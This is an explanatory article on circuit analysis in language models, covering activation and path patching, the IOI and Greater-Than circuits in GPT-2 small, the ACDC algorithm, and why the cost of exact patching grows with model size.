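# Scaling circuit analysis from GPT-2 small to billion-parameter models

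## What a circuit is and how activation patching tests one

Circuit analysis is a method of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. A language model takes in a text and scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Circuit analysis picks one narrow task the model does well, such as naming the right person at the end of a sentence, and looks for the small part of the network, called the circuit, that performs it. The main tool is activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites one internal value with the value it takes on a different text, lets the rest of the model run, and checks whether the answer changes.

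Much of the best-known work used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers disagree about whether the method still works on models hundreds of times larger, partly because "scale" can mean several things.

### The transformer as a graph

Most current language models are transformers, and most circuit work uses the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each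 token in the vocabulary.

There are two types of layer, attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention layer consists of heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. A head moves information from one token position to another, using three kinds of vector that it computes from the stream: a query at the receiving position, and a key and a value at each position it could draw on. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight that position gets. The head then uses those weights to sum the values, which carry the information, and writes the result to the stream. An MLP layer passes the stream at each position through a bank of neurons, without moving information between positions.

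All of this fits naturally into a graph. The components are the nodes, and an edge runs from one component to another if the output of the first enters the input of the second. Because the stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 has as its input

embedding + (output of component 1) + (output of component 2) + …

with one term for every component in the layers before it. A head in layer 2 therefore has an edge straight to a head in layer 9, however many layers lie between. (Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it, makes this slightly untidy.) An earlier head can act on a later one through its query, its key or its value, and these count as different edges if the researcher draws the graph finely enough.

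Researchers are free to choose how finely to divide a model's computational graph into nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists the options: whole heads and MLP layers, separate queries, keys and values, single neurons, or a separate node for every token position. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) assigns one node to each MLP layer and four to each attention head. A circuit is a subgraph of the chosen graph, so two people can study the same behaviour in the same model and report circuits of very different sizes.

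### Patching one component

A patching experiment needs two prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use this pair:

- Clean: "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Ashley gave a drink to"

The clean prompt shows the behaviour. Michael appears twice, so the drink must go to Jessica. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The corrupted prompt differs by one word and repeats no name, so nothing singles out Jessica.

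The experiment also needs a metric, one number that measures the behaviour. A common choice for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of "Jessica" minus the logit of "Michael". It should be clearly positive on the clean prompt and much lower on the corrupted one.

To test a component n, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the value of n. Then comes a run on the clean prompt in which n, when the model reaches it, gets the saved value instead of its own. Everything after n recomputes as usual. Writing M for the metric, the effect of the patch is

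I(n) = M(clean run with n set to its corrupted value) − M(clean run).

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean run and 1 with n patched. Then I(n) = −2, which means n was contributing a good deal to the right answer. A component that was pushing towards the wrong name would give a positive I(n). Kramár and colleagues average I(n) over many prompt pairs and use the absolute value of that average as the importance of n. Each patched run measures the effect of one component on one pair, so every other component needs its own run.

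The result depends on the pair of prompts, because patching traces only the *difference* between them. A component that recognises that a person's name should come next does the same thing on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, however much the model relies on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several corruptions of an IOI sentence and what each one reveals. Applied to the sentence above, the list is roughly as follows. Bringing in Ashley reveals components that register whether a name repeats at all. If Jessica hands over the drink instead, the answer changes to Michael, and the patches trace both the recipient's name and its place in the sentence. If the two names are swapped throughout ("When Jessica and Michael went to the bar, Jessica gave …"), the recipient is still named second, so the patches trace the name but not the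 place.

Good pairs take work to build. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit discovery, calls this the practical bottleneck that has largely limited the field to a small set of standard tasks.

The choice of metric also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because components add to the residual stream and the logits are close to a linear function of it. Probabilities are nonlinear, so raising a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell, and a patch that damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit.

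### Noising and denoising

The experiment just described is called noising. The researcher puts corrupted values into a clean run and looks for what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher puts clean values into a corrupted run and looks for what restores the behaviour. Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda insist that the two are not symmetric, and they give a toy example.

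A model might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer activates when both words are present there, raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising either component breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, but denoising the head has no effect because "Peace" is still missing.

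The value copied into the neuron came from a fully clean run, so it already reflected the head's work. Restoring a late component brings in the results of everything that fed it, so a researcher who only denoised would wrongly conclude that the neuron did everything. Noising, by contrast, can miss components that matter. If two components can each do the job alone, corrupting only one leaves the other to do it, and neither looks important.

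Instead of taking replacement values from a second prompt, some studies insert zeros (zero ablation) or the component's average over many texts (mean ablation). Zero ablation can disrupt behavior unrelated to the task, because zero has no special meaning inside a network and later layers may depend on the component's usual average. Values from a matched prompt tend to keep the model closer to its normal state.

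### From components to edges

Patching a component changes the input of everything downstream of it. The result says that the component matters and leaves open which later parts use it. Path patching narrows the intervention to a single connection. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, joined by a residual stream. On an input x the output is

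y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The output of f₀ appears twice, once inside f₁ and once on its own, because f₀ has one edge to f₁ and another straight to the output. Let x′ be the corrupted input. Patching the component f₀ replaces both appearances:

y = f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x′) + x.

Patching only the edge from f₀ to f₁ replaces just the first:

y = f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

If the metric changes in the second case, f₁ was using f₀'s output. If it changes only in the first case, f₀ was affecting the model's output directly.

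This separates two arrangements that look identical when whole components are patched. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Only the second has a direct edge from A to the output.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to trace the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small backwards from the logits. They replaced each head's activation only along paths that reached a chosen receiver without passing through another head. Paths through MLP layers still counted as direct because they did not intervene on MLPs. Whether an effect counts as direct therefore depends on how the researcher defines the graph.

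### When a subgraph counts as a good circuit

Patching one thing at a time yields a list of candidates. To test them together, the researcher keeps the proposed circuit C intact, replaces everything outside it, and averages the metric over the task. This average is F(C), and F(G) is the same average for the whole model G. Wang and colleagues set three criteria.

A circuit C is faithful if it alone performs like the whole model G, so that |F(G) − F(C)| is small. The "Nobel Peace" circuit is not faithful without its attention head, because the neuron never receives "Nobel".

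Completeness asks that the circuit contain everything the model uses for the task. Their test is to knock out the same set of components K in both the circuit and the model and see whether the two still agree. For every K inside C,

|F(C∖K) − F(G∖K)|

should be small, where ∖K means "with K also knocked out". Take a model with two identical, separate subcircuits, either of which is enough for the right answer. A proposed circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete: knock that one out everywhere, and the proposed circuit is empty while the model still answers correctly.

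A circuit C is minimal if it has no idle components. For each component v in C, there should be some set K of other components such that, once K is removed, removing v as well clearly changes F. The whole model, treated as its own circuit, is faithful and complete, but it is not minimal if even one head plays no part in the task. The set K accounts for redundancy. In the model with twin subcircuits, removing part of one twin changes nothing until the other twin is removed.

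In practice, the criteria have become looser. The number of sets K grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so checking them all is impractical. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) follows other recent work in using a simpler test of completeness, in which researchers remove the circuit and check whether the model then fails at the task. Few studies claim to have found the smallest possible circuit. Most report the circuit's size alongside its faithfulness so that readers can judge the tradeoff.

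A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the rest of the model, and according to *CircuitKIT*, changing that replacement can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size from four discovery methods. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher score agreed less often with the full model's answers on new prompts. They argue that replacing everything around a circuit changes its inputs, so a circuit can score well by tolerating those changes. They measured agreement on patched runs too, so both measures are imperfect, but the conflict between them is reason enough not to treat a small difference in faithfulness as evidence that one circuit is more accurate.

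### Three ways of failing to scale

People who say circuit analysis does not scale may mean any of three problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

Exact patching may require too much computation because it takes a separate run for every component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Faster methods can address this problem.

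Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of every patch at once. This avoids most of the computation of patching each component exactly, but it sometimes scores an important component near zero. One exact patch exposes a false positive, but finding a false negative requires patching the components that scored low. Even exact patching can miss two components that matter only jointly if they are tested one at a time.

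Researchers may also find a circuit but be unable to explain it. Patching shows which parts matter, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that this kind of localisation does not consider what those parts compute. Conmy and colleagues likewise treat explanation as a separate step after their algorithm has finished. One obstacle is that a head or neuron often serves several unrelated purposes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this makes circuits of such components dense and hard to read. More computing power does not obviously make circuits easier to explain. Wang and colleagues encountered the difficulty in a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up. They again found a small set of heads that directly influence the logits, but some of those heads did not attend to either name, so the explanation from GPT-2 small did not cover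 them.

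## How the IOI study and ACDC found circuits in GPT-2 small

Two founding studies of circuit analysis used GPT-2 small. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced by hand how the model performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates much of the patching.

GPT-2 small suited this work because OpenAI had released the weights, so anyone could read and overwrite the model's internal values. With only 124 million parameters, it also runs quickly, which helps when a study needs thousands of patched runs. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, call its size ideal for low-level study, but they had to design a task simple enough for such a small model.

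The model must also perform the chosen behaviour reliably. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 IOI sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of them. The logit difference averaged 3.56. Later papers report weaker results. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* covers all nine million sentences that fit one of the two name orders, and reports that the model fails for a noticeable share of names, including Lisa. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent, though probably on a stricter measure. Wang and colleagues counted only whether the right name beat the wrong one, and the right name got 49 per cent of the probability on average, so another word could still have ranked first.

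### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the output

A person could complete the earlier sentence, "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one left over. Wang and colleagues argue that attention heads in GPT-2 small do roughly this. They used path patching, working backwards from the logits, and took replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. They write 9.6 for head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

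Wang and colleagues first patched each head's direct path to the logits at the final word, "to". Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the recipient's name, here Jessica. To check that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name and computed the resulting logits. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers called these three the name mover heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower their logits. The researchers speculate that these negative name movers help the model hedge, which would limit the penalty for confident mistakes during training.

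The name movers must attend to Jessica rather than Michael because of their queries or the keys at the names. Jessica's key comes from a position before Michael's name repeats, so it probably holds little information about the task. Wang and colleagues therefore traced the queries. Four heads feed into them: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. At "to", these heads attend mostly to the second "Michael". When the researchers patched all four, the name movers shifted attention from Jessica back towards the first "Michael". The researchers called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, Michael.

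These heads could steer the name movers away from Michael by passing on his name, his position in the sentence, or both. To separate the two signals, the researchers patched in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. Reversing the name signal, so that it indicated Jessica, lowered the difference to 1.77. Reversing the position signal alone took it to −0.99, so that the model now preferred Michael, and reversing both took it to −3.16. A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7 per cent of the baseline:

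logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal is coded as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal. It probably encodes relative position, because adding words before the first name left the result unchanged.

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "Michael" while attending to the second, so earlier heads must have brought that information there. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed two routes. Duplicate token heads at the second "Michael" attend directly to the first. Induction heads attend to the word after the first "Michael", which is "and". They rely on previous token heads, which store information about each word at the word that follows it. The information stored at "and" is therefore about "Michael", and it matches the second "Michael". Induction heads normally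 help a model continue a repeated phrase, in this case by predicting "and" again. In the IOI circuit, their output mainly marks "Michael" as a repeat and indicates where the name first appeared.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, listed here roughly in the order in which the model runs them.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Store a trace of "Michael" at "and" |
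| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Link the second "Michael" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Link the second "Michael" to "and" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from Michael |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to Jessica and copy her name |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers are missing |

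### Testing the circuit, and where judgement came in

Wang and colleagues then applied their three criteria. Knocking out every head outside the circuit reduced the logit difference by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the performance. This is a good faithfulness score, but a much simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, did better, with a gap of only 0.1.

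The 26-head circuit was more complete than the 13-head circuit, but not fully complete. When the researchers knocked out random sets of heads, or one whole class at a time, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model and the 13-head circuit did not. They then searched for the most damaging sets, adding one head at a time. With some of these sets knocked out, the 26-head circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly all of the original effect. The model differs from the circuit only in having the heads outside it, so those heads must matter once certain others are gone. The damaging sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

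The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, the researchers found a set of other heads whose removal made that head account for at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference. The weakest backup heads accounted for barely more than that.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that if the model relies on spotting repeated names, repeating the correct answer, Jessica, should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Jessica had a good day" before the last clause raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned Michael instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Still, the prediction is a different kind of evidence from a faithfulness score, because it concerns sentences that were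 not used to find the circuit.

Path patching produced numbers at each step, but the researchers chose which input of a head to follow. They assigned roles largely by looking at attention patterns and designing a test for each guess. They classed as backup heads the eight heads outside every other class whose effect passed 2 per cent, a choice they describe as arbitrary. In a workshop abstract, Wang and colleagues count 28 heads in the circuit instead of 26, so its boundary evidently changed.

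The IOI study also left the MLP layers out of its search, although knocking out the first one reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other MLP layer alone does little, but knocking out all the later ones together takes the difference to −1.1. The 26-head circuit therefore explains how information moves between words when the MLP layers are left intact.

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by knocking out whole heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats the test edge by edge and finds that the circuit's score depends heavily on such choices in how the test is run.

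### Greater-Than, a circuit with MLP layers

Hanna and colleagues used the same backward search on sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible completion is 33 or higher. Their metric was the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the others, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 per cent. For the corrupted prompts, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes nearly every two-digit completion valid.

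This time the search included MLP layers, which turned out to do most of the computation. Seven attention heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) attend to the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence. At that position, MLPs 9, 10 and 11 raise the probability of later years, while MLP 8 affects the output mostly through those three. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the IOI circuit, so a head can belong to circuits for different tasks.

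The score was still 72.7 per cent when everything outside the circuit received the corrupted prompts. It fell to −36.6 per cent when only the circuit received them, which means the model then favoured years before the start date.

Hanna and colleagues located the circuit more completely than they explained it. Most of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 have almost no direct effect on the task. No single neuron computes "greater than", but the ten most important ones roughly do so when their outputs are added together. The researchers could not establish how the MLPs compute it. They also found that the same circuit can produce wrong answers. Given a war that "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY stands for two digits, the model uses the circuit to predict years later than YY, although a war cannot start after it ends.

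### How ACDC prunes the graph

Conmy and colleagues noticed that these studies followed a common routine. The researcher first picks a behaviour, with prompts and a metric to measure it, and then decides how finely to divide the model into nodes. The last step, and the only one ACDC automates, is a long series of patching experiments to remove the parts of the model that the behaviour does not need.

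The algorithm needs a way to measure how far a pruned graph H has drifted from the full model G. Conmy and colleagues use the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token:

D(G‖H) = Σ G(t) · log(G(t) / H(t)),

where the sum runs over every possible next token t. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With a threshold τ chosen in advance, ACDC runs as follows:

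1. Start with H equal to the whole graph, and sort the nodes from output to input.
2. Take the first node and one of the edges that enter it.
3. Remove the edge by sending its value from the corrupted prompt along it, and run the model.
4. If D(G‖H) rises by less than τ, drop the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, and then for each remaining node.

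A graph with four edges shows how this works. Head A reads the input, head B reads only A, and the output reads both heads. The example uses τ = 0.10 and the invented KL values below.

| Edge tested | KL before | KL after | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |
| A → output | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Drop |
| A → B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.91 | Keep |
| Input → A | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.91 | Keep |

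ACDC returns the chain input → A → B → output, with a KL divergence of 0.04. At a threshold of 0.03, it would have kept all four edges. At a threshold of 1, it would remove the first edge and then every later one, because nothing would connect B to the output.

ACDC compares each removal with the current subgraph H, which has already lost some edges, so many small losses can add up even though each one is below τ. The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tests the edges into a node, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their tasks. The search is greedy and never reconsiders an edge it has dropped. Chen and colleagues point out that such a search finds only part of a set of interchangeable components.

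### What ACDC recovered and what it missed

On the IOI task, with the threshold τ set to 0.0575, ACDC returned a subgraph with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. These nine heads are enough to do the task. They include name movers and S-inhibition heads, but Conmy and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the nine also include previous token heads. The run used 50 prompts from a single template, treated each head as one node, and took eight minutes on one A100 GPU.

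A finer graph of GPT-2 small, with separate nodes for queries, keys and values, has 32,923 edges. An ACDC run with the threshold τ set to 0.00398 kept 443 of them. Conmy and colleagues' edge-by-edge version of the IOI study's circuit has 1,041 edges.

For Greater-Than, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues also count all five types of component as recovered. However, their version of the manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found only about a quarter of it. Some of the missing edges may not matter, since Conmy and colleagues had to guess at part of the wiring when they listed the manual circuit's edges. The result is good evidence that ACDC can avoid false positives at a well-chosen threshold, but much weaker evidence about false negatives.

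To avoid relying on one threshold, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many of them. For each run they recorded the share of the manual circuit's edges that ACDC found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing. It varied a good deal with the metric and with the values used to replace removed edges:

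| Task and replacement values | AUC with KL divergence | AUC with the task's own metric |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| IOI, zeros | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Greater-Than, corrupted prompt | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Greater-Than, zeros | 0.701 | 0.491 |

The task-specific metric is the logit difference for IOI and the probability difference for Greater-Than. The run that found 68 correct edges used the probability difference, but across the full range of thresholds, ACDC did no better than guessing with that metric. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no manually found circuit to compare against, and so can't tell which threshold works.

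Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence partly because ACDC can push a task metric well past the full model's score. Some of their IOI subgraphs reached a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. However, no setting worked best in every test. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros and did much worse with corrupted values, the reverse of the IOI result.

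ACDC's clearest omission was the negative name movers. When it optimised the logit difference, ACDC did not find them at any threshold, because these heads lower the right answer's logit and removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds, along with heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that the IOI study does not mention. Those extra heads could be mistakes by ACDC or gaps in the manual circuit, and we cannot tell which from this comparison.

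ACDC has also helped researchers study a behaviour that had no manually identified circuit. Conmy and colleagues describe a project on sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small continues with "he". MLP layers mattered more here than in IOI. The most connected node was MLP 7 at the word "is", which has no gender information by itself. The project's researchers then checked the attention patterns in an ordinary run and found that they were consistent with the route ACDC had found.

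### A known answer for later methods

These hand-traced circuits gave researchers another reason to use GPT-2 small, because they could run a new discovery method on IOI or Greater-Than and compare the result with a published circuit. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) did this in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* with the faster method they proposed as a replacement for ACDC.

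*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) still uses the heads of the IOI circuit as a test set, because other researchers had already established their roles. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) offers some independent support for the circuit. Its experiments swapped the values of heads at the last word between prompts and looked for the smallest set of heads that produced nearly the full effect. That set was three of the four S-inhibition heads. The best pair of heads scored 0.466 against a target of 0.9, and no single head scored above 0.073.

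However, a published circuit is an imperfect benchmark for circuit-finding methods. Conmy and colleagues warn that manual circuits probably include edges that do nothing and leave out others that matter. Syed and colleagues make a similar point about their own benchmark. A method scores lower if it finds a real component that the original researchers missed than if it misses that component too.

Researchers are now testing AI agents that look for circuits themselves, and the IOI circuit's fame also makes those tests harder to interpret. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5. The description names the main classes of heads but credits the study to Anthropic, although most of its researchers worked at Redwood Research. An agent that reports the right heads may therefore be repeating its training data without having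 found them by experiment.

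## Why the cost of exact patching grows with the model

ACDC pruned a coarse graph of GPT-2 small in eight minutes on one A100 GPU. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, ran the same algorithm on a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and it took about five hours on the same type of GPU. The usual argument that exact patching cannot scale much further has four premises:

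1. Exact patching needs about one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) for every item tested, where an item is a component or an edge.
2. A deeper or wider model has more items.
3. Each pass costs more in a larger model.
4. Every additional prompt pair repeats the whole sweep.

The total compute is the number of items to patch times the compute per pass times the number of prompt pairs. The first two factors both grow with the model, so the total grows faster than the model does.

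The first premise almost follows from the definition of patching. Wu and Barez count two passes per edge, one with the patch and one without, but a researcher who saves the result of the unpatched run needs only one per edge. That factor of two doesn't affect comparisons between models.

The cost of a pass depends on the model's size and the prompt's length. According to the analysis in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, it is roughly proportional to

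S·n·d²·(2 + f) + S·n²·d,

where S is the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream, n the number of tokens, and f how many times wider the MLP is than the stream. In a standard transformer, S·d²·(2 + f) is proportional to the number of parameters in the layers. The second term matters only for long prompts: with f = 4 and d = 4,096, it adds about 4 per cent at 1,024 tokens. For the short sentences used in most circuit studies, cost therefore grows roughly in line with parameters.

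Exact patching has to be repeated for every prompt pair, and even a small task can produce many pairs. Kramár and colleagues used a reduced version of IOI with only six names, which still gave 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 pairs.

### Counting the edges

Suppose a model has L layers, numbered from zero, each with H attention heads and one MLP, and every head has separate query, key and value inputs. A head in layer l can read the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs in the l earlier layers, which makes 1 + l(H + 1) sources. Each source connects to each of the head's three inputs, so the heads of layer l together receive 3H(1 + l(H + 1)) edges.

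The MLP in layer l runs after the heads of its own layer and reads them too, which gives it 1 + H + l(H + 1) edges. The logits read everything, which adds 1 + L(H + 1). The total is

edges = Σ [3H(1 + l(H + 1)) + 1 + H + l(H + 1)] + 1 + L(H + 1),

where the sum runs over l from 0 to L − 1.

In GPT-2 small, layer 0 receives 49 edges, layer 11 receives 5,340, and the whole model has 32,491. (The finer graph that ACDC searched has 432 more, three for each of the 144 heads, probably because it also includes the links from a head's query, key and value into the head itself.) The formula also reproduces the counts Wu and Barez give for three larger models. The last column below estimates the compute needed to patch every edge once on one prompt pair, assuming that the compute for each pass is proportional to the number of parameters.

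| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Parameters | Edges | Cost of a full sweep (GPT-2 small = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 124 million | 32,491 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32 | 1.2 billion | 386,713 | 115 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 1.5 billion | 2,235,025 | 830 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 32 | 8 billion | 1,592,881 | 3,200 |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how many edges a search must test. GPT-2 XL has more edges than Llama-3-8B, with less than a fifth of the parameters, because the largest term in the formula, about 1.5 L²H², grows with the square of the total number of heads, LH. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, while Llama-3-8B has 1,024, each twice as wide.

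In a family of models whose heads all have the same width, doubling both the depth and the number of heads per layer multiplies the number of edges by 16 and the number of parameters by 8. Patching every edge then takes about 128 times as much compute.

### What the bill comes to

Llama-3-8B has 49 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, and each pass takes about 65 times as much compute, which gives the factor of 3,200. The formula gives GPT-2 Large 810,703 edges, so ACDC tested about 45 a second in its five-hour run on that model. If the time per edge grows in proportion to parameters, ACDC would take roughly four days on one prompt in Llama-3-8B. This is probably an overestimate, because a short prompt leaves much of a GPU idle, especially with the smaller model.

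Four days is practical for a research group that wants one circuit for one task, but much less so for Wu and Barez, who want to explain a model's answers to individual user prompts and would have to repeat the run for each one. They ruled out ACDC for that reason and used gradient methods, which took less than ten seconds per prompt on GPT-2 Large. Averaging over the 120 pairs of the small IOI set would also mean repeating the run for each pair, for a total of 191 million passes in Llama-3-8B.

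Patching single neurons takes far more computation. Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron nodes because each of its roughly 2.6 million neurons is counted once for every token of a 1,024-token prompt. Patching them all would run about 2.8 trillion tokens forward through the model. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, each of which also needed a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Patching every neuron node on a single prompt pair would therefore take about two thirds of the computation that trained the model. Patching the edges between neurons would take even more, since there are more than three trillion of them at a single token position.

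### Coarser components and batches

The simplest way to reduce the number of passes is to patch fewer, larger components. Patching each attention head and MLP layer once takes 1,056 passes in Llama-3-8B, compared with 156 in GPT-2 small. Kramár and colleagues say that patching large components on short prompts poses no performance problem and that their faster methods would bring no benefit there. Long prompts can make the number of passes large again, since patching each layer separately at each token takes 81,920 passes for an 80-layer model and 1,024 tokens.

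Less coarse graphs leave more edges to patch. Giving each head a single input instead of three would cut the edge count of GPT-2 small only from 32,491 to 11,611, and the results would no longer show whether one head affects another through its query, key or value. The IOI study relied on that distinction.

A researcher could also patch components first and then test only the edges between the strongest ones. Fifty heads have at most 3,675 edges between them, whatever the size of the model. But the first sweep discards any component with a small effect of its own, so a strict one would probably remove most of the backup name movers in the IOI circuit.

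Running many patched runs in a batch on one GPU, or splitting a sweep across several GPUs, shortens the wait. Batching also lowers the cost if the GPU would otherwise be partly idle, but once the GPU is full, each further run adds the same amount of GPU time. A researcher can also reuse the activations from layers before the patch, because the patch doesn't change them. If the patched components are spread evenly over the model's depth, this saves about half the work, but the work still grows just as fast with model size.

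Some searches are also hard to batch. Each decision in ACDC depends on the earlier ones, so the algorithm can run several prompts together for the same edge but cannot simply test a thousand edges at once. Kramár and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with a search that always opens the most promising group of nodes next. When they ran a batch of groups together, some were not the most promising, and they had to adjust the algorithm so that no group waited too long.

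### Searching blocks before single nodes

Testing many nodes in one pass reduces the number of passes much further. In a method Kramár and colleagues call Blocks, the researcher shuffles the nodes into groups of equal size and patches each group together. The researcher then patches the nodes individually, working through the groups from largest effect to smallest.

Suppose only one of a million nodes matters. With blocks of 1,000 nodes, testing every block takes 1,000 passes, and testing each node in the best block takes another 1,000. Blocks of 100 would need 10,000 passes for the first stage, and blocks of 10,000 would need 10,000 for the second. A version called Hierarchical avoids choosing a single block size by nesting blocks inside larger ones. If each block splits into ten, the search tests ten blocks at each of six levels and finds the node in about 60 passes.

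Searching by block is less reliable in real models. If the nodes in a block do not interact, the block's effect is roughly the sum of their effects. When one node raises the metric by 2 and another in the same block lowers it by 2, the block scores zero and the search may never test its nodes individually. A block of a thousand nodes with an effect of 0.002 each scores 2, so it outranks a block whose single important node has an effect of 1. If nodes do interact, a block can have a large effect that none of them has alone.

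Both methods must also repeat the search for every prompt pair. Subsampling, another method from the same study, does not. Each run draws a new prompt pair and patches a random set of nodes, in which every node has the same probability p of appearing. The estimate for a node n is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. Every run thus adds a little information about every node. If nodes interact only in pairs, the expected value of the estimate is

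I(n) + p × (sum of the interactions between n and all other nodes).

If a node's own effect is 0.2 and its interactions add up to 5, then with p = 0.02 the method's estimate will average 0.3. A smaller p reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier, because fewer runs include the node.

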